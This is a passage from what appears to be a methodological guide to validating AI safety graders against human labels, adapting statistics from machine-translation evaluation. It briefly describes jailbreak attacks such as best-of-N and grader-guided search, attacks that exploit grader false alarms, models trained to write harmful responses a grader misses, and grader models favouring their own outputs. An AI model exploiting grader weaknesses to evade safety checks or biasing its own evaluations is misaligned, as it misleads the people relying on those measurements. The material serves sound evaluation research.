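A bootstrap estimates the uncertainty in the agreement by resampling the data. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2021) shows how to do this for metrics that score summaries, and the same method works for safety graders. The data form two grids, one of human labels and one of the grader's, with a row for each model and a column for each prompt. To resample, the team draws rows, columns or both at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the agreement. The team repeats this at least a thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form a 95% confidence interval.

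| What the team redraws | What the interval applies to | How often it contained the correlation on held-out data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts (BOOT-INPUTS) | These models, on new prompts | 58% to 70% |
| Models (BOOT-SYSTEMS) | New models, on these prompts | 76% to 81% |
| Both (BOOT-BOTH) | New models, on new prompts | 82% to 98% |

For the last column, Deutsch and colleagues split the systems and documents into halves, calculated a 95% interval on one half, and checked whether it contained the correlation on the other. They repeated this 1,000 times on each of three data sets. Their target of 95% is a little strict because the second half has its own sampling error. Even a correct interval for the true correlation would contain a second, independent estimate only about 83% of the time. Intervals made by redrawing only the prompts fall short of both 95% and 83%. Redrawing only the prompts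 is also the easiest mistake to make, because a team with thousands of prompts and eight models gets a reassuringly narrow interval that ignores the larger source of error, the choice of models.

The intervals from BOOT-BOTH were wide. For ROUGE-2, which counts the word pairs a summary shares with a human-written one, the interval for Kendall's τ ran from 0.49 to 0.74 with 58 summarisation systems, and from −0.09 to 0.84 with 16. With 16 systems, then, ROUGE-2 might order anywhere from 9% to 54% of pairs wrongly. The true figure is probably not at either extreme, but a safety team may have only six or eight models, which would probably make the interval even wider.

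With very few models, the bootstrap can fail. If a grader puts four models in the right order, every redrawn set of them will be in the right order too, so the interval for pairwise accuracy runs from 1 to 1. Counting the possible orders gives a better sense of the uncertainty. Four models can be ordered 24 ways, so a random order would be right 1 time in 24. If several of the models are checkpoints of one model, the team should redraw them as a group, since the grader probably makes the same mistakes on all of them.

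### Does one grader beat another?

When a team compares two graders on the same responses and against the same human labels, an unlucky sample tends to lower both scores. The difference between the scores can therefore be much more certain than either score alone, so overlapping intervals don't necessarily mean the graders are equally good.

The Williams test takes this into account. Its null hypothesis is that graders A and B have the same Pearson correlation with the human scores. If r_A and r_B are those correlations and r_AB is the correlation between the graders, the test statistic is

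t = (r_A − r_B) × √[(n − 1)(1 + r_AB)] / √[2K(n − 1)/(n − 3) + (r_A + r_B)²(1 − r_AB)³/4]

where K = 1 − r_A² − r_B² − r_AB² + 2 × r_A × r_B × r_AB. The team compares *t* with a t-distribution with n − 3 degrees of freedom. Suppose that across eight models A correlates with people at 0.95, B at 0.80, and the two graders with each other at 0.85. Then *t* is 1.93 and the one-sided p-value is 0.056, so even this large gap is not quite significant. If the graders correlated with each other at only 0.70, the p-value would be 0.089, because less of their error would be shared.

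Thompson and colleagues report that WMT adopted the Williams test in 2016 and replaced it in 2021. The test assumes normally distributed scores and has trouble detecting differences when correlations are modest. In WMT's 2019 data for German to English, it found 81 significant differences among 231 pairs of metrics. When Deutsch and colleagues lowered the correlations from an average of 0.9 to 0.6, the test found three.

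They proposed permutation tests instead. These work like the test inside soft pairwise accuracy, except that they swap labels between two graders instead of two models. The three versions differ in what they swap together. PERM-SYSTEMS swaps all of a model's labels at once, PERM-INPUTS swaps all the labels for a prompt, and PERM-BOTH decides separately for every response. PERM-BOTH works like this:

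1. Standardise each grader's scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, so that a swap does not mix two scales.
2. Calculate each grader's agreement with the human labels, and subtract B's from A's. Call the difference δ.
3. For every response from every model, flip a coin. On heads, swap A's score with B's.
4. Recalculate the difference in agreement with the shuffled scores.
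5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 at least 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a difference larger than δ.

For statistics with few possible values, such as pairwise accuracy on six models, it is safer to count shuffles that equal δ as well.

Deutsch and colleagues tested the power of these methods by comparing the metric ROUGE-1 with a damaged copy that scored only a random part of each summary. With 16 systems, PERM-BOTH detected the difference most often, while the Williams test and a bootstrap test almost never did at the system level. WMT now uses PERM-BOTH to rank metrics. At WMT25, Lavie and colleagues ran up to 1,000 shuffles per pair of scorers and stopped early when the result was clear.

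Deutsch and colleagues expect a PERM-BOTH result to hold for new systems as well as new inputs. That seems too optimistic when there are many prompts and few models. Suppose A orders four models perfectly and B reverses one pair. With thousands of prompts, each shuffled grader is an almost even mixture of A and B on every model, so the difference between the two shuffled graders is close to zero. A's lead then looks highly significant, although adding a fifth model could eliminate that lead. The power experiment did not measure how often the tests found a false difference, so it could not have revealed this problem.

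PERM-SYSTEMS is more conservative here. Four models allow only 16 patterns of swaps, including the original, so its p-value cannot fall below 1 in 16. A team should run both tests. If only PERM-BOTH is significant, the graders do differ on these models, but the team has little evidence about which would do better on other models.

Comparing many graders also makes false positives more likely. Ten versions of a grader's prompt make 45 comparisons, and at a threshold of 0.05 about two would look significant even if all ten were equally good. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. After applying it within groups of comparisons, Deutsch and colleagues found that only two metrics, QAEval and BERTScore, beat the old ROUGE metrics in several settings. In WMT's published rank clusters, two scorers that don't differ significantly may still get different ranks,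 because the procedure goes down the list and starts a new cluster at the first scorer that differs significantly from any scorer already in the current one.

### Noise in the human ratings

Even a perfect grader will disagree with noisy human labels, especially when people label far fewer responses than the grader does.

If the five models' harm rates of 2%, 4%, 5%, 6% and 8% are exactly right, their variance is 5 squared percentage points. Human rates based on 100 responses per model would have a sampling variance of about 4.7, nearly as large. Even a grader that gave the true rates would typically correlate with these human rates at only about 0.72. With 1,000 responses per model, the correlation would be 0.96.

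In general,

observed r = true r × √(human reliability × grader reliability)

where reliability is the share of the variance in measured harm rates that reflects real differences between models. The correlation between two independent sets of ratings estimates it. Dividing by the square root gives the correction for attenuation. If a grader correlates with people at 0.70, two sets of human ratings correlate at 0.64, and the grader's own noise is negligible, the corrected value is 0.70 / √0.64, or about 0.88.

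This correction is risky with few models. For eight models, the Fisher interval around a reliability of 0.64 runs from −0.12 to 0.93. That interval includes a reliability of 0.40, which would give an impossible corrected correlation of 1.11. The correction also assumes that the raters' errors are unrelated to the grader's. If both mistake confident nonsense for dangerous instructions, the observed agreement is too high, and the correction raises it further. A team should always report the uncorrected figure alongside the corrected one.

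Reducing the noise in the first place is better. Wei describes how WMT once chose its number of raters. The organisers had about 100 people judge each of a small number of translations, found how many judgements it took for the average to settle, and then collected that many for each remaining translation. A safety team could do the same with a few dozen responses and perhaps ten raters.

### The human ceiling

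The team measures the human ceiling by treating a second set of human ratings as another grader's output and calculating its agreement with the first set using the same statistic.

At WMT25, comparing the entries with a second set of human annotators changed how some of the results looked. In the task of highlighting translation errors, the best main entry had an average F1 of 13.5%, while the second annotators reached 47.5%, so there was plenty of room for improvement. But for English to Japanese, the second annotators reached only 12.0%. One entry's 10.1% would look very poor without that human figure, which was low because people also disagreed about where the errors were.

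The word "ceiling" is a little misleading, because a scorer can exceed it. When Lavie and colleagues tested the detection of disastrous translations from English to Icelandic, GPT-4.1 reached an F1 of 54% and the second annotator 46%. A scorer that judges more consistently than a single annotator can agree better with the first set of annotations than the second annotator does.

In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) built a test for graders around this comparison. They had 54 language models mark 1,994 answers to factual questions against reference answers, giving each no credit, half credit or full credit. Three trained annotators marked the same answers. To pass the first step, a grader's scores had to have a correlation of at least 0.80 with the annotators' average score, and 36 of the 54 graders passed.

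The second hurdle was agreement on the actual marks. A grader that scores everything slightly too low can have an excellent correlation and a poor kappa. Han and colleagues averaged each grader's kappa with the three annotators and compared it with the annotators' kappa with one another, which averaged 0.801:

z = (grader's average kappa − humans' average kappa) / standard deviation of the humans' kappas

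A grader counted as human-like if its *z* was between −1 and 1, and 23 did. Another four scored above 1 and were classed as super-consistent, so 27 passed. GPT-4o was among the graders that passed the first test but failed the second, with a correlation of 0.818 and a kappa of 0.728.

The second hurdle is a good idea, but the pass mark is fragile because the standard deviation in the formula comes from only three numbers, one for each pair of the three annotators. Lowering the limit on *z* from 1 to 0.5 would cut the number of passes from 27 to 18, and raising it to 1.96 would increase the number to 33. Only five graders had a kappa of at least 0.801. Han and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the super-consistent graders are more reliable than people or just ignore the subtleties that people disagree about.

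Safety teams can copy the design, with more raters, but they should not expect similar numbers, because marking an answer against a reference is much easier than judging harm. The test covers only single answers, not rankings of models.

### From a gap in harm rate to a chance of being right

A developer whose grader reports 4% for one model and 6% for another wants to know how likely people are to agree with the grader about which is safer. Overall pairwise accuracy does not give the probability for a gap of that size, and the earlier table of gaps for six models had too few pairs for a reliable estimate.

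Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, answered the question for translation metrics using 6,530 pairs of systems that people had rated. They sorted the pairs by the gap between the two metric scores. For each size of gap, they took the 300 pairs closest to it and counted how many the metric had ordered as people did. They then fitted a smooth curve and read off the gap that each level of agreement requires:

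| Pairs ordered as people ordered them | BLEU gap | COMET-22 gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| 70% | 1.39 | 0.35 |
| 80% | 2.34 | 0.56 |
| 90% | Never | 0.94 |

With a large enough test set, almost any gap between two systems becomes statistically significant, though the gap itself stays about the same size. A significant gap in a grader's scores may therefore not mean that people's scores would differ significantly. In the WMT25 results, a gap of 1.5 points in GPT-4.1's scores was enough for 80% confidence that those scores differed significantly, but the gap had to be 6.1 points for the same confidence that people's scores would. For Claude 4, the two figures were 1.1 and 3.7.

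A safety team can build a similar table for its grader:

1. Collect every pair of models for which it has human labels and labels from the current version of the grader, including pairs from earlier validations that used the same rubric.
2. For each pair, record the gap between the two graded harm rates and whether people put the models in the same order.
3. Separate pairs with low harm rates from pairs with high ones. With 500 prompts per model, the difference between 1% and 3% has a standard error of about 0.9 points, while the difference between 40% and 42% has one of about 3.1. The same 2-point gap is good evidence in the first case and almost none in the second.
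4. Group the pairs by size of gap and calculate the share in each group that the grader ordered correctly.
5. Put an interval around each share by redrawing models, since pairs that share a model are not independent.

Few teams will have 300 pairs for each size of gap, since even 25 models give only 300 pairs in total. Twelve models give 66, enough for three or four broad groups. If the grader ordered 16 of the 20 pairs in one group correctly, the 95% interval would run from about 58% to 92%, and it would be wider once the team allowed for pairs that share a model.

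The human labels also limit what the small-gap groups can show. If two models have true harm rates of 4% and 6% and people label 100 responses from each, the labels will rank the models correctly only about three times in four. A grader that always ranked models by their true rates would therefore disagree with the human ranking on about a quarter of such pairs.

The biggest danger is using the table for a kind of comparison it wasn't built from. Kocmi and colleagues found that when one system was an improved version of the other, a gap of 2 BLEU points matched human preference about 90% of the time. When different teams had built the two systems, the same gap matched it about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement fell much less for CometKiwi, a trained metric. A lab that builds its table from successive checkpoints of its own model should therefore not use it to claim that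 its model is safer than a competitor's.

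## Finding graders that err more on some models or attacks

A table built from one lab's checkpoints can be wrong for a competitor's model because the grader may make different mistakes on that model's outputs. To check for this, a team needs human labels for every system in the comparison.

### Measuring error rates system by system

1. Have people label responses from every system to the same prompts.
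2. For each system, calculate the share of harmless responses that the grader flagged and the share of harmful ones that it flagged. If the team oversampled flagged responses, it has to weight the counts first.
3. Calculate a 95% interval for the difference in each rate between two systems.
4. Check whether a difference inside that interval could have produced the reported order.

Grader 2 in the earlier example reported harm rates of 12.1% for model X and 10.8% for model Y. Suppose human raters judge 200 responses from each model to be harmless, and the grader had flagged 16 of X's and 4 of Y's. Its false positive rates are then 8% and 2%, and the confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2 to 10 points. Even a difference at the low end of that interval could produce the reported 1.3-point gap in harm rates, so the team can't claim that Y is safer.

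With 50 harmless responses per model and the same rates, the interval would run from about −2 to 14 points. The difference would no longer be significant, but the team can trust the ranking only if the interval excludes differences as large as the reported gap. For a grader with a false positive rate of about 5% on both models, excluding a difference of 1.3 points takes roughly 2,200 harmless responses per model. A team with that many human labels could simply compare the human harm rates directly. For a reported gap of 10 points, about 40 harmless responses per model are enough, so the check is most useful for large gaps.

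When a grader misses more harmful responses from one model or attack than from another, the graded harm rate shifts by the difference in true positive rate multiplied by the true harm rate. A 20-point difference shifts the graded rate by 2 points when 10% of responses are harmful and by 12 points when 60% are. A team comparing attacks that often succeed therefore needs to label plenty of harmful responses too.

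With many systems, some error rates will differ by chance, so the team uses a permutation test. It takes the responses that people called harmless and records the difference between the highest and lowest false positive rates. It then shuffles the grader's labels among systems within each prompt 1,000 times. If few shuffles give a difference as large as the real one, the grader's errors are uneven across systems.

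Uneven error also affects pass marks. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates a grader's error rates from a small human-labelled set, then uses them to convert a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the graded failure rate. For a true limit of 5%, Grader 2's limit would be 12.1% on X but 6.4% on Y. At a graded rate of 9%, X would pass and Y would fail.

### Why precision is the wrong thing to compare

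Precision is the share of flagged responses that are really harmful. Measuring it takes less human labeling than measuring the error rates, because people only have to read the responses the grader flagged. But precision depends on how common harmful responses are. Grader 1 has the same error rates on X and Y, yet its precision is 27% on X and 44% on Y because Y produces more harmful responses. Lower precision on one model is therefore not evidence that the grader's error rates are different for that model.

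A measure from translation research has a similar weakness. Von Däniken and colleagues replace each metric score with the average human score of all translations, from any system, that received that metric score. They average these converted scores for each system and subtract the system's actual average human score. The result, called the expected deviation, is positive for systems the metric overrates. For XCOMET on Chinese to English, it ran from −0.82 for the system people ranked first to 2.00 for the one they ranked last, a range of 2.82.

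To see how much of this was noise, they split each system's ratings into random halves ten times and treated the 20 halves as separate systems. The largest range for any one system was 0.68, so chance does not explain the observed range of 2.82. The evidence is much weaker for English to German, where people had rated only 460 segments per system. There the observed range was 2.83, and the largest range from splitting one system was 2.44.

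However, even a metric that treated every system alike would show some of this pattern. A high score is more likely to be a mistake when it goes to a bad system's translation than to a good system's. Converting scores with an average over all systems therefore overrates the worst systems and underrates the best, without changing their order. XCOMET's largest deviations were indeed for the three worst systems. The measure is a useful warning, but a team with yes-or-no labels can avoid the problem by comparing true and false positive rates across models or attacks.

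### Screening with a second grader

Human labels are expensive, and a second grader can help a team decide which responses people should label. In *Position*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) ran ten attacks on 25 models and graded all 5,269,564 responses with both the HarmBench classifier and the small trained version of StrongREJECT. StrongREJECT consistently gave lower success rates, as expected from its stricter definition of success. But the gap between the graders varied by up to 25 points for particular attacks and up to 24 across models, including among four models that all derive from Mistral 7B.

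The gap between two graders' harm rates can vary across models even if each grader's error rates are constant. If one grader catches more harm than the other, the gap grows with the true harm rate. Plotting one grader's harm rates against the other's is a better test for uneven errors. For single responses, if both graders' error rates are constant, all the models fall on a straight line apart from noise. Human raters should therefore first label responses from models far from the line. The plot cannot reveal mistakes that both graders share.

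Beyer and colleagues also reexamined a published comparison that included human labels, in which OpenAI compared its model o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful prompts.

| | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | *p*-value for the difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe responses, automatic grader | 87.5% | 78.9% | 0.004 |
| Safe responses, human check | 92% | 90% | 0.38 |

Beyer and colleagues estimated the automatic figures from a chart. The models stayed in the same order, but the lead was no longer clear and could easily be due to chance. If the grader missed no harm, its false positive rate was about 5% on o1 and 12% on Claude. The original study's broader conclusion also rested on larger internal tests, and Beyer and colleagues do not dispute that conclusion.

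Differences in response length may be one reason a grader errs more on some models or attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues cite earlier work in which reported attack success fell as models wrote longer responses, and suggest that grader errors may vary with length. Beyer and colleagues recommend grading complete responses, because that is what users would see.

### JuStRank and bias towards particular models

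The most thorough study of how graders misrank particular models, *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024), concerns general quality. It tested how well 48 graders ranked 63 language models. Eight of the graders were reward models, which are trained to give a response a quality score. The other 40 were ten language models, each prompted in four ways. Every grader scored every model's answers to 500 difficult prompts. The human ranking used for comparison came from votes on Chatbot Arena and covered 59 of the models.

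The best grader, Qwen2.5-72B, had a Kendall's τ of 0.83 with the human ranking, which means it put about 91% of pairs in the same order. This slightly overstates its agreement, because it is the best result from many graders and several ways of combining their scores. A reward model with only 8 billion parameters reached 0.82. The prompt mattered nearly as much as the model. Graders that gave each response a score averaged 0.74 or 0.75, while those that compared it with a fixed model's response averaged 0.71.

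A model's win rate against another is the share of prompts, leaving out ties, on which the grader scores its response higher. Gera and colleagues then compared these win rates with human win rates for 968 pairs of models and measured two traits.

*Decisiveness* is how far a grader exaggerates the gap between a strong model and a weak one. When people preferred the stronger model about 80% of the time, Llama 3.1 405B, acting as the grader, tended to prefer it more than 90% of the time. Gera and colleagues describe each grader with an S-shaped curve that maps human win rates to the grader's win rates and is controlled by one number, α. At α = 1 the two rates match, and at α = 2 a human win rate of 80% becomes about 90%.

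*Bias* towards a model is the average difference between its graded and human win rates:

bias towards A = average over opponents B of [graded win rate of A over B − human win rate of A over B]

A decisive grader would seem biased towards every strong model, so Gera and colleagues first adjust the human win rates using the grader's curve. The grader's bias towards a model is the win rate it gives that model minus the adjusted human win rate. Its overall bias is the standard deviation of these differences across all models.

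More decisive graders ranked models better (a correlation of 0.55 with τ), and more biased ones ranked them worse (−0.56). The two traits were almost unrelated (−0.07), and together they account for a little under 60% of the variation in ranking quality. Bias goes with worse ranking partly by definition, because the disagreements with people that count as bias also lower τ. The result for decisiveness is more informative. A decisive grader needs fewer responses to separate two models, which helps someone choosing between them but misleads anyone who wants to know the size of the gap.

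Many graders shared the same biases. People ranked GPT-4-0613 27th, but its median rank among the graders was 38th. Most graders strongly favoured another model, Athene-70B, and often put it first. Averaging many graders would not have corrected either mistake.

These figures do not transfer directly to safety. The models date from September 2024 or earlier, and voters chose the response they preferred, not the less harmful one. The human votes also came from outside the 500 test prompts. Gera and colleagues chose the two sets of prompts to be similar, but if a model happened to do worse on the test prompts, the grader would look biased against it. A safety team can avoid this problem by having people and the grader label the same responses. It can then plot graded harm rates against human ones and look for models far from the line, much as Gera and colleagues looked for bias after allowing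 for decisiveness.

### When graders face jailbreaks

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides the strongest evidence that safety graders err more on some models or attacks. It tested five attacks on four open-weight models, from Gemma 3 1B to Qwen 3 32B, using 100 harmful requests from HarmBench. One attack sampled many responses to the unchanged request. The others made small random changes to the request, had a second model rewrite it, or searched for text to append to it, in one case guided by a grader's feedback.

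People then rated 6,642 responses from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers rated 2,370 themselves and hired labellers for the rest. They checked 90 of the hired labellers' ratings and agreed with 95% on whether the response was harmful. In total, 1,437 responses, or 22%, were rated harmful. The paper prints 78% for harmful and 22% for harmless, but its counts show the percentages are swapped.

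Four specialised graders then labelled a subset of 2,746 responses. Half the responses for each combination of model and attack were harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The graders' average accuracy was 57% according to the paper's text and 53% according to a caption. Changing the score cut-off for harmful responses would not have helped much. On Llama 3.1 8B, the area under the ROC curve for one grader, JailJudge, ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, where 0.5 is chance.

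The errors depended on the combination of model and attack. With plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses but 58% of Gemma 27B's, and plain requests were among the hardest cases to grade for Llama. A team therefore needs labels for each combination whose rank matters, because it can't work out a grader's errors on a combination by adding separate effects for the model and the attack. The study had at least 105 labels for every combination.

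### How far the near-chance result goes

To save money, the researchers had people label only the responses that StrongREJECT had flagged, since most attempts ended in an obvious refusal. But this removes the easy cases and keeps the ones that StrongREJECT wrongly flagged. If every grader wrongly flags the same 20 of 1,000 harmless responses, a second grader is right on 98% of the full set but on none of the 20 that the first grader flagged. So the near-chance accuracy is not comparable with the 85% or 90% that other studies report on broader samples.

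Because of this selection, the study also doesn't measure how often graders miss harm. Its accuracy figures are therefore a poor estimate of any grader's error rates in ordinary use, but they are good evidence that a second specialised grader corrects few of the first one's false alarms.

The four graders were older specialised models such as Llama Guard 3, not frontier models, and a current general-purpose model might do much better on the same responses. Some of the disagreement may also come from different definitions. The human raters judged whether the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions would not work, while StrongREJECT rewards specific and convincing answers.

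The low share of harmful responses doesn't necessarily mean that StrongREJECT has a high error rate. Best-of-N, the attack that makes small random changes, used up to 10,000 attempts per request, so even a false positive rate of 0.1% could produce about ten false positives on a single request.

In one comparison, best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the grader's precision on that attack. This correction is reasonable if an evaluation stops at the first flagged response, but it underestimates an attack's success when the attack produces many flagged responses to the same request. At a precision of 10%, one flagged response has a 10% chance of being harmful, but ten independent ones have a 65% chance of including at least one that is. The researchers make a similar calculation and recommend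 collecting several flagged responses per request. The result shows that best-of-N's reported lead was unsupported, but it doesn't establish that it was the weakest attack.

Combining graders did not solve the problem. On several requests the four graders agreed almost unanimously and were still usually wrong. When the other three had all mislabelled a response, the fourth could be right as little as 17% of the time. The researchers raised average accuracy to 70% by keeping only the 41 requests that graders handled best. That makes comparisons more reliable but leaves out the kinds of harm that are hardest to grade.

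### When someone optimises against the grader

A grader can err more on some models by accident, for example when a model refuses in an unusual way. Selection can also cause uneven errors. An attack that keeps whatever the grader flags will collect false alarms, and one that uses the grader's score to guide its search may increasingly produce them. Training a model against a grader can have the opposite effect, because the model may learn to write harmful responses that the grader misses.

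*A Coin Flip for Safety* offers weak evidence of this effect, from one grader on one model. When grading Llama 3.1 8B's responses, JailJudge did worst on the attack guided by a grader's feedback and best on the same attack without feedback. The researchers also found that human ratings of harm did not rise as the attacks progressed. But they had labelled only flagged responses, so the optimisation might still have increased the number of harmful responses without making each one worse.

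At WMT25, the soft pairwise accuracy of COMET22 and at least one other scorer rose when Lavie and colleagues left out translation systems that developers might have tuned on metrics. The remaining systems were mainly general-purpose language models and public translation services.

| Scorer | All systems | Systems unlikely to be tuned on metrics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| COMET22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| Polycand-1, a new metric similar to COMET | 0.606 | 0.684 |
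| Sentinel-cand, which sees only the translation | 0.572 | 0.684 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.840 |
| Command R7B, a small language model | 0.568 | 0.478 |

COMET22's gain is unsurprising because developers often tune systems on it. Few developers are likely to have tuned on Polycand-1 or Sentinel-cand, but those metrics may have gained because systems tuned on one trained metric exploited weaknesses that similar metrics share. Some of the change could also come from using a different and smaller set of systems, since Command R7B's score fell by 0.09. Even so, the gains across the COMET family are unlikely to be just noise.

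If safety graders behave the same way, a developer who trains a model against one grader cannot get an independent measurement from another grader built on similar data.

### Graders that favour their own outputs

A language model can be a biased grader even when no one is optimising against it. Many studies find that models prefer their own responses, or those of models from the same developer. This preference is hard to separate from real quality, because a strong grader's own responses may actually be better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) discusses this problem, along with earlier work suggesting that models favour text to which they assign high probability.

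*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) avoids most of it by comparing how a model ranks its own answer to a medical question with how outside graders rank the same answer. Every model ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside graders did. Hiding the models' names changed this effect by only about 8%, so most of it did not depend on being told who wrote the answer.

An accurate grader can still favor its own outputs. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) measured twelve graders on an instruction-following test and calculated a self-preference ratio for each, where 1 means no preference. All twelve ratios were above 1, though most of the intervals included 1. GPT-5 was the most accurate grader and also had the highest ratio, 1.66 (interval 1.10 to 2.35). In JuStRank, by contrast, Gera and colleagues found self-preference in some cases but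 no consistent pattern.

A safety grader may plausibly be more likely to miss harm in its own responses, because a model that considers a piece of advice harmless is more likely both to give it and to approve it as a grader. Removing the model's name would not affect this. The error would show up as a lower true positive rate on the grader's own responses, so measuring error rates separately for each system would catch it.

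*CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, includes a check that takes less work. Its three graders were also among the models under test, so it recalculated every model's failure rate using each grader alone. The comparisons between models changed little relative to the variation between repeated runs. This is good evidence that no single grader's preference for its own family determined the results, but the check would not reveal a bias that all three graders shared.

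### A separate grader for the final measurement

In machine translation, *metric interference* means using the same metric both to improve a system and to evaluate it. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) describes earlier studies in which this inflated systems' scores and weakened their correlation with human judgement. Some of those studies recommend using a different metric for the final evaluation.

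*Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) generated several translations of each text and used one metric, KIWI22, only to choose among them. It evaluated the chosen translations with five other metrics and, for English to Japanese, with human ratings. One of the five, XCOMET, belongs to the same family as KIWI22, so agreement from the less closely related metrics and the human raters is more convincing.

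A safety team can do the same by keeping one grader out of training, checkpoint selection and attack search, and using it only for the final comparison. Ideally, that grader should come from a different developer than any model under test and use a different method from the grader used in the earlier steps. If every suitable grader is related to one of the models, the team can at least report the ranking with each grader left out in turn.

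A new grader may still make the same mistakes as the old one, so people should also read responses from the final systems. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 by hand for each new attack, defence or model. If the grader wrongly flagged 5 of 100 harmless responses, the 95% interval for its false positive rate would run from about 2% to 11%. A sample of that size is large enough to catch a grader that fails badly on a new system, but too small to confirm a difference of a few percentage points between two models.

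## Control graders and challenge sets

A grader can agree with human raters without detecting harm if it responds to a feature that usually accompanies safe responses. For example, language models tend to apologise when they refuse a request. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) point out in *Safer or Luckier?* that if 80% of the safe responses in a validation set contain an apology, high agreement with people doesn't show whether the grader recognises safety or just apologies. A grader that relies on apologies would fail on a model that apologises and then complies with a harmful request.

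Translation researchers check automatic graders in two ways. A control grader lacks information it needs to grade properly, so its agreement with human raters shows how much agreement is possible without that information. A challenge set contains pairs of outputs that differ in one known respect, so researchers know how the score should change.

### Metrics that see only half the translation

Perrella and colleagues (2024) introduced control graders, which they called sentinel metrics, to translation research in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*. One scores a translation using only the source text, and another uses only the translation. Both were trained on past human ratings, so the source-only metric may have learned that some texts usually get poor translations. But it gives every translation of a text the same score, so it can't identify the better of two.

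A metric that is given only the source text, and not the translation, can still score well on some statistics. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) reports that such a metric had a correlation of 0.262 with human scores and ranked 13th when all translations were pooled. When only translations of the same source text were compared, its correlation was zero and it ranked 25th. Perrella and colleagues recommended comparing translations only within the same source text for this reason, and WMT's item-level measure now does so.

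A grader can also score well by using only the prompts. Suppose a model responds harmfully to 24 of the 40 most provocative prompts in a test and to 4 of the other 160. A grader that flagged every response to those 40 prompts and no others, without reading any of them, would agree with people on 180 of the 200 labels. Its kappa would be 0.65, almost as high as the 0.68 of Grader 2, which did read the responses.

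This prompt-only grader is useless for comparing models, because it gives every model a harm rate of 20%. To detect this flaw, a team can take the prompts on which only one of two models responded harmfully and count how often the grader flagged only the harmful response. That count is zero for the prompt-only grader.

Comparing within one source text does not expose every control, as the WMT25 results from Lavie and colleagues show:

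| Scorer | What it sees | Soft pairwise accuracy | Item-level accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source-only control | Source | 0.509 | 0.193 |
| Translation-only control | Translation | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | Both | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| GPT-4.1 | Both | 0.849 | 0.489 |

The translation-only control can judge fluency but not accuracy, yet it ordered systems better than COMETKiwi and six other real scorers. Leaving out systems tuned on metrics widened the gap (0.684 for the control and 0.551 for COMETKiwi), so those systems do not explain COMETKiwi's poor result. GPT-4.1 orders systems far better than the control, so it must be using more than fluency there, but it does no better than the control at the item level.

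The source-only control also helps to interpret the test of spotting disastrous translations. For English to Egyptian Arabic, the control reached an F1 of 76%, probably by flagging every translation, which would give that score if about 61% of them were disasters. Eighteen real scorers also got 76%, including TASER-No-Ref, one of the best at ordering systems. A safety grader that flags everything can likewise get a high F1 when an attack usually succeeds.

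### Controls for a safety grader

| Control grader | What it uses | What good agreement would suggest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt-only grader | The prompt and the rubric | The models got different prompts, or the statistic mixes prompts |
| Refusal detector | Phrases such as "I can't help with that" | The models differ mainly in how often they refuse |
| Response length | Number of words | Harmful responses are longer, perhaps because refusals are short |
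| Capability score | Results on a general benchmark | Safety and capability go together in this set, so a grader that rewards polish could do well |

The prompt-only grader should use the same language model and rubric as the real grader, so that the missing response is the only difference. For length and capability, the team has to decide in advance which direction counts as safer, because otherwise it could pick whichever direction happens to fit.

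Here is how a control can change the reading of a validation. Five models have these rates:

| Model | P | Q | R | S | T |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harm rate, human labels | 3% | 6% | 10% | 15% | 24% |
| Harm rate, language-model grader | 5% | 8% | 13% | 17% | 27% |
| Responses without a refusal phrase | 20% | 30% | 40% | 45% | 60% |

The grader and the refusal detector both put all ten pairs of the five models in the same order as the human raters. The grader's ranking is therefore no evidence that it recognises harm, because counting refusals is enough to rank these models correctly.

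The grader may be doing more than counting refusals, since two methods can produce the same ranking for different reasons, and the grader's rates are much closer to the human ones. Replacing the grader with a phrase search would also be unsafe, because the next model might rarely refuse and still answer safely.

Adding such a model would separate the two explanations. Suppose model U has a harm rate of 4% but uses a refusal phrase in only 30% of its responses. The refusal detector would rank it as the most harmful of the six and get four of the 15 pairs wrong. If the grader gave U a rate of 7%, it would still order every pair correctly.

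The team can also test graders on responses from the original five models. On average, 39% of these models' responses contain no refusal phrase, but people labelled only about 12% of all responses harmful. If no harmful response contains a refusal phrase, about 70% of the responses without one are harmless. The refusal detector flags every response in this group, so a grader that separates the harmful ones from the harmless ones is doing something the control can't.

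StrongREJECT passed a test of this kind in a study by Souly and colleagues. It ranked attacks much as people did, unlike the grader that searched for refusal phrases.

With very few models, a control can also do well by luck. If a team tries four unrelated controls on four models, the chance that at least one ranks them perfectly is 16%. With five models, it is about 3%. The earlier permutation tests are worth running on the difference between the grader and its best control, as if the control were a rival grader.

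### Pairs that differ in one respect

Control graders can show that a validation was too easy, but they don't show what the safety grader responds to. *Machine Translation Meta Evaluation through Translation Accuracy Challenge Sets* (Moghe, Fazla and colleagues, 2025) observes that averages over a large test set don't show this either. A challenge set tests one suspected weakness at a time.

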